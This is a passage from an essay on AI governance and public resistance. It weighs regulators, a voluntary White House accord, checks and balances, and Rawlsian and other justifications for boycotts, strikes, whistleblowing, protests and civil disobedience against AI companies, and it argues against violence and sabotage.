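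An AI authority that ran the world's only permitted frontier model would be more dangerous still. Whoever controlled it might be more powerful than any company is now, and nobody could escape by moving abroad. Member states could restrain it by leaving or withholding funds, but if they could do so easily, it couldn't enforce much. An authority that inspected data centres without owning any would be safer. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this for nuclear material and can report violations to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

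The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids creating a strong regulator. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

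The accord gives officials no new legal power to misuse, but citizens can't enforce it, and no legislature approved it. It leaves the president's existing power over the companies intact. He can press a company informally, for example by hinting that its government contracts are at risk, and courts may find such hints hard to review. Anthropic signed four days after it lost in Washington. That doesn't show that anyone pressured it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company in its position makes such a promise freely.

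### Dividing power over AI

If every remedy can be misused, it makes sense to divide power so that no one can act entirely alone. James Madison defended the US Constitution in 1788 by arguing that officials would restrain one another if each had the means and motive to resist the others. *The Digital Gorilla* proposes similar checks and balances among its four actors, one of which is AI. It would apply them to five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over knowledge), narrative, authoritative and physical.

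In the election example, the legislature could make the rules for the assistant and an electoral commission could test it for slant. The governing party should not be able to dismiss the commission's members. The company would run the assistant and remain free to criticise the rules. Citizens' groups could see the test results and sue either the company or the commission, and courts would have to decide urgent cases before polling day. A minister who wanted the assistant to favour the government would then need the company to cooperate, the commission to ignore the slant, and citizens' groups to miss it.

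This arrangement would fail if the parties meant to check one another cooperated instead. A company that wants military contracts and a minister who wants its technology may both prefer to keep test results secret. Citizens' groups have the least money and information, so they would need a legal right to the results and help with legal costs. It is also doubtful whether AI systems should count as a separate party. If an assistant does what its developer trained it to do, giving it a separate role would mostly give the developer a second role.

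Checks also take time. If the commission, a court and the legislature must all agree to withdraw a dangerous model, people may copy it before they do. If all three must approve a medical system, patients may die waiting. A sensible rule would let one body order a short suspension and require a court to confirm any longer one.

*The Digital Gorilla* acknowledges that its proposals rely on liberal-democratic institutions, so they offer least to people whose rulers have already dismantled those institutions. Even where the institutions survive, someone has to be willing to use them. Minow quotes the historian Timothy Snyder's remark that "most of the power of authoritarianism is freely given." An electoral commission that can legally refuse a minister's request will still grant it if its members are afraid of him.

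## What may people do when institutions do not respond?

Suppose the electoral commission is too frightened of the minister to test the assistant, and the courts won't hear a complaint. Voters who object then have to act for themselves. They have six main options, and each suits some complaints better than others.

| Means | What people do | Ground it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to use a system, even when told to | Individual rights |
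| Boycott | Agree to stop buying from a company until it changes | Uncontrolled power |
| Strike | Stop work together until an employer accepts their terms | Economic leverage |
| Whistleblowing | Disclose wrongdoing or danger they learned of at work | Collective goods |
| Lawful protest | March, sign petitions or publish letters | Democratic authority |
| Civil disobedience | Openly and peacefully break a law to change a law or policy | Rights or democratic authority, after lawful appeals fail |

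Some American school districts have given pupils mental-health chatbots. A pupil can refuse to confide in one without anyone's agreement, and this protects her own thoughts immediately, but it doesn't limit the company's power over other pupils. A boycott can, by making it expensive for a company to ignore its customers. The bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 and 1956 worked partly because most of the city's bus passengers were Black. An AI company loses much less when someone deletes a free account than the bus company lost when a regular passenger stopped riding.

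Whistleblowing helps most when the public can't discover a harm for itself. An engineer who knows that her company trained its AI assistant to favour the Greens can tell voters something that no poll would reveal. The law only partly protects her. Since August 2026, the EU has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act. A Californian law in force since January 2026 mainly covers safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and a political slant is very unlikely to count as one.

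### Rawls and Delmas on breaking the law

Civil disobedience is harder to justify than the other means, because the protesters break a law that their fellow citizens' representatives made. The American philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of when they may do so in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience* reproduces in part. In his view, civil disobedience is an appeal to the majority's sense of justice. The protesters act in public, avoid violence and accept their punishment, which shows that they are sincere and still respect the law in general. They can break a different law from the one they oppose, for example by trespassing. He sets three conditions:

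- The injustice is substantial and clear, such as denying a minority the vote. People should usually leave disputes about economic policy to ordinary politics, because they turn on statistics and guesswork.
- The protesters have already made normal political appeals in good faith, and these have failed. They need not have tried everything, and in extreme cases they need not have tried at all.
- If several groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they coordinate, so that together they don't destroy respect for the law.

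These conditions apply only to a nearly just democracy. Rawls sees much less difficulty in justifying resistance to a corrupt and unjust system.

The danger of human extinction from AI does not easily meet the condition of clear injustice, because citizens cannot easily check the forecasts needed to judge it. It is clearer that the public has never voted on the danger, but people who can still vote for a party that would regulate AI have not lost their political liberty. If a government used AI to remove its critics from the electoral register, that would easily meet the condition.

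Conscientious refusal has looser conditions, because someone who refuses an order isn't trying to change the majority's mind. Rawls says a soldier doesn't have to obey an evil command while he waits for an appeal. Likewise, the pupil doesn't have to petition the school board before she stops talking to the chatbot.

Delmas (2018), in *A Duty to Resist*, argues that the reasons philosophers have given for obeying the law can require disobedience when institutions are unjust. These reasons are to support just institutions, to be fair to others who obey, to help people in danger, and to honour ties to fellow citizens. She discusses the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the American South in 1961 in defiance of segregation and helped to persuade the federal government to enforce its own law. Crooked Timber's *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018) contrasts her position with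 the "standard view" that Rawls represents. Delmas also defends some covert or evasive disobedience, such as smuggling refugees to safety.

A duty to resist must depend on what people know and how much they would suffer for resisting. If an engineer finds that a model helps people make dangerous viruses and her managers ignore her, she probably has a duty to tell the authorities. Her duty is weaker if losing her job would get her deported, and an ordinary user who knows nothing about the danger has no such duty.

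### When the target is a company

Nobody has a duty to obey a company, so people need no special justification for refusing its products or asking others to do so. Rawls's conditions matter again when protesters break the law to oppose a company. In early 2025, police in San Francisco arrested members of Stop AI, a small group, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The protesters were not objecting to trespass law, and the employees they obstructed were only trying to get to work.

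People should usually ask legislators to regulate a company before they block its doors, even though they can't vote out its board. Officials can also give them a better hearing. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, proposes that a public body publish the terms of an AI contract before signing it, let the people affected question them, and explain which objections changed the agreement. Protesters who had been through such a process would find it harder to claim that nobody had listened.

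Rawls's condition that protesters appeal to the majority's sense of justice can apply to protests against companies, but only if the protesters are really addressing the public. An hour-long blockade that gets people talking about AI may qualify, but one meant to cost OpenAI so much money that it gives in is closer to a threat, and Rawls says that civil disobedience must not be one. Delmas's argument applies to companies more easily, because a duty to help people in danger holds whether a government or a company put them there.

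### Resistance as loyalty

In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) defend resistance to governments that use AI without proper authority. They draw on early modern Protestant writers who saw government as a covenant, or binding agreement, between ruler and people. According to one such text, the *Vindiciae contra Tyrannos* (1579), a king who breaks the covenant releases his subjects from obedience. Resistance is then "a duty of fidelity to the covenant", because those who resist are upholding terms the ruler has violated.

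Mei and Broyde argue that people may refuse an AI system that intrudes on their conscience before it harms them, if the threat is credible. They cite a 1943 case in which the US Supreme Court held that schools could not force Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag, and ask how a state-funded chatbot that gives children moral guidance differs from the flag salute. One difference is that the salute was compulsory, so their argument is strongest where pupils can't avoid the chatbot.

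They concede that American constitutional law recognises no general right to resist. Their argument covers private systems only when the state adopts them, so in the imagined region with one dominant assistant, it would help a benefits claimant but not Tom, whom a private employer rejected.

It is also unclear who decides that a government has broken the covenant. If each citizen may decide, someone who thinks AI regulation is tyranny can also claim to be defending the constitution. The *Vindiciae* largely avoided this problem by leaving active resistance to magistrates and other representatives, while private people could only refuse to obey. Mei and Broyde similarly want bodies such as tribal governments and tenants' councils to be able to reject AI systems within their domains. An elected school board could then refuse the chatbot for everyone, while a pupil could refuse it for herself.

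### Writers on strike

The 2023 strike by American screenwriters involved about 11,500 people and lasted 148 days. Besides the rule that studios can't make them use AI, the writers won a rule that AI output does not count as literary material. A studio therefore can't generate a first draft with AI and pay a writer the lower fee for rewriting it. Studios must also disclose when material they give writers came from AI.

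The strike suited writers who feared losing their bargaining power, but the terms protect only those a studio hires. Their union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than the season before, although this had more to do with studios making fewer programmes than with AI.

The contract also didn't settle whether anyone could train AI on the writers' scripts. In December 2024 the union complained that studios had done nothing to stop technology companies from copying the scripts. Writers could seldom sue, because the studios usually own the copyright. A strike also puts no direct pressure on an AI developer that doesn't employ the writers. The contract ran only until May 2026, so the writers had to bargain over AI again.

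### A letter from AI employees

By the end of July, 1,171 people from leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published that month. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" this work. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the ability to slow the work down, not for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, because he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

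The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that both companies made supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment. The signatories say that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, so even people who run these companies may have reason to join in resistance, odd as that may seem. If that is true, a public appeal to government is the right means, since governments can bind all the competitors at once.

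But the employees also have bargaining power, which they did not use in the letter. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. If researchers at all the leading companies refused to automate AI research until governments agreed on limits, the companies would struggle to continue. A refusal at only one company would mostly help its rivals. But a joint refusal would let a few thousand well-paid people decide something that affects everyone, so the researchers would have a better case if they demanded a public decision rather than a particular result.

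### A declaration and a march

*Pro Human Declaration*, the campaign page for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, asks for a million signatures, which the organisers plan to take to policymakers and company executives. The declaration's five headings include keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentration of power. Such broad aims help attract signatures, but they also let ministers say they already agree. No one is obliged to reply to the declaration, whereas a million valid signatures on an EU citizens' initiative oblige the European Commission to reply, though not to propose a law.

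On 21 November 2026 hundreds of people marched from near the BBC's offices in central London to Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). The organiser, Pause AI UK, wants development of the most advanced models halted. One marcher quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* asked for a moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely.

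An earlier march, in February, went to the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) says that more than 300 people took part and demanded that chief executives publicly support a pause. Downing Street is a better destination for people who object that the public has had no say, because the public would still have no say if a chief executive decided to pause. The February campaigners also made a democratic demand. They wanted the government to back citizens' assemblies on AI and implement their decisions, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* announced another march for 5 December, followed by a public discussion of the results of a citizens' assembly.

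Numbers are a weak guide to how much support these groups have. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that two people attended the first Pause AI UK protest in 2023. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up within days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and a warning from the AI researcher Jacob Coxon that AI could kill everyone. Two months later, hundreds marched, far fewer than had signed up.

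### Proportion, openness and lawful channels

The letter, the declaration and the marches were all lawful, so none of them has to meet Rawls's conditions. But lawful action can still do too much harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* cites Joseph Raz's point that a legal strike by ambulance workers may hurt people more than minor vandalism. If staff at the benefits office stop using the assistant for a week, some claimants may be unable to buy food. The staff could reduce the harm by continuing to process urgent claims.

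Openness helps distinguish protesters from ordinary criminals. Brownlee (2023), in *Expert Report for R. v. Breen*, treats climate activists' willingness to be seen and to bear the risks as a sign of conscientiousness. But some acts are impossible if people announce them first. Edward Snowden secretly copied documents about mass surveillance by the US government and identified himself only later, yet some philosophers count his leaks as civil disobedience. An employee who leaks an AI company's documents has even less need to give her name if others can check the documents without it.

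Protesters should also first try lawful channels that could work in time. *one year of pauseai uk*, for example, describes Pause AI UK volunteers meeting members of the European Parliament as well as marching. A complaint that takes three years cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous model next month. Protesters could be justified in skipping it, but only if they have good evidence that the model is dangerous.

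Violence fails these tests. Rawls thinks it is incompatible with an appeal to other people's sense of justice. His critics reply that violence can also send a clear message, and one of them, John Morreall, defends an assault on a slave owner who was chasing a runaway. His example is persuasive because the assault would stop an immediate wrong that the law permitted. An attack on an AI researcher would not stop the work, since thousands of others would continue it. The attacker would also have to plan it in secret, and would bypass legislators who could still act.

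Even a danger as great as AI killing everyone can't justify an act that probably wouldn't prevent it, though someone who expects that outcome may think any act is proportionate. An attack would be more likely to discredit everyone who wants a pause than to prevent the danger. The attacker would also be risking other people's lives without their consent, which is what he accuses the companies of doing.

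Damage to property is more disputed. Pacifists have hammered on the nose cones of nuclear warheads, and some philosophers consider this non-violent because the damage is minor and clearly related to the message. Cutting the power to a data centre is different, because the protesters can't know whether a hospital depends on the data centre.

### Does a minority have a right to block what others want?

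In 2013 protesters in the Philippines tore up a trial plot of Golden Rice, which scientists had modified to reduce vitamin A deficiency, a condition that can blind children. Families who might have benefited had no say. A defender of AI could make the same complaint about a few hundred protesters who want to stop a technology that hundreds of millions of people use. On this view, people who dislike AI may avoid it themselves but have no right to keep it from others.

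A good objection to sabotage and long blockades is that a minority that could veto any technology would have uncontrolled power over everyone else. But people who refuse, boycott or march leave others free to use what they like. A strike can stop a business, but the strikers withhold only their own work, which they don't owe to the customers.

The objection also assumes that the majority has made a decision, but using an AI assistant doesn't authorise its developer to build superintelligence. Protesters who briefly delay a project to get a public vote on it are not overriding the majority. If a legislature approves the project after a fair hearing, they should stop obstructing it unless it violates basic rights that no majority may remove, though they can keep arguing against it.

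Foreigners whom the project endangers have less reason to accept the legislature's decision, and fewer lawful ways to oppose it.
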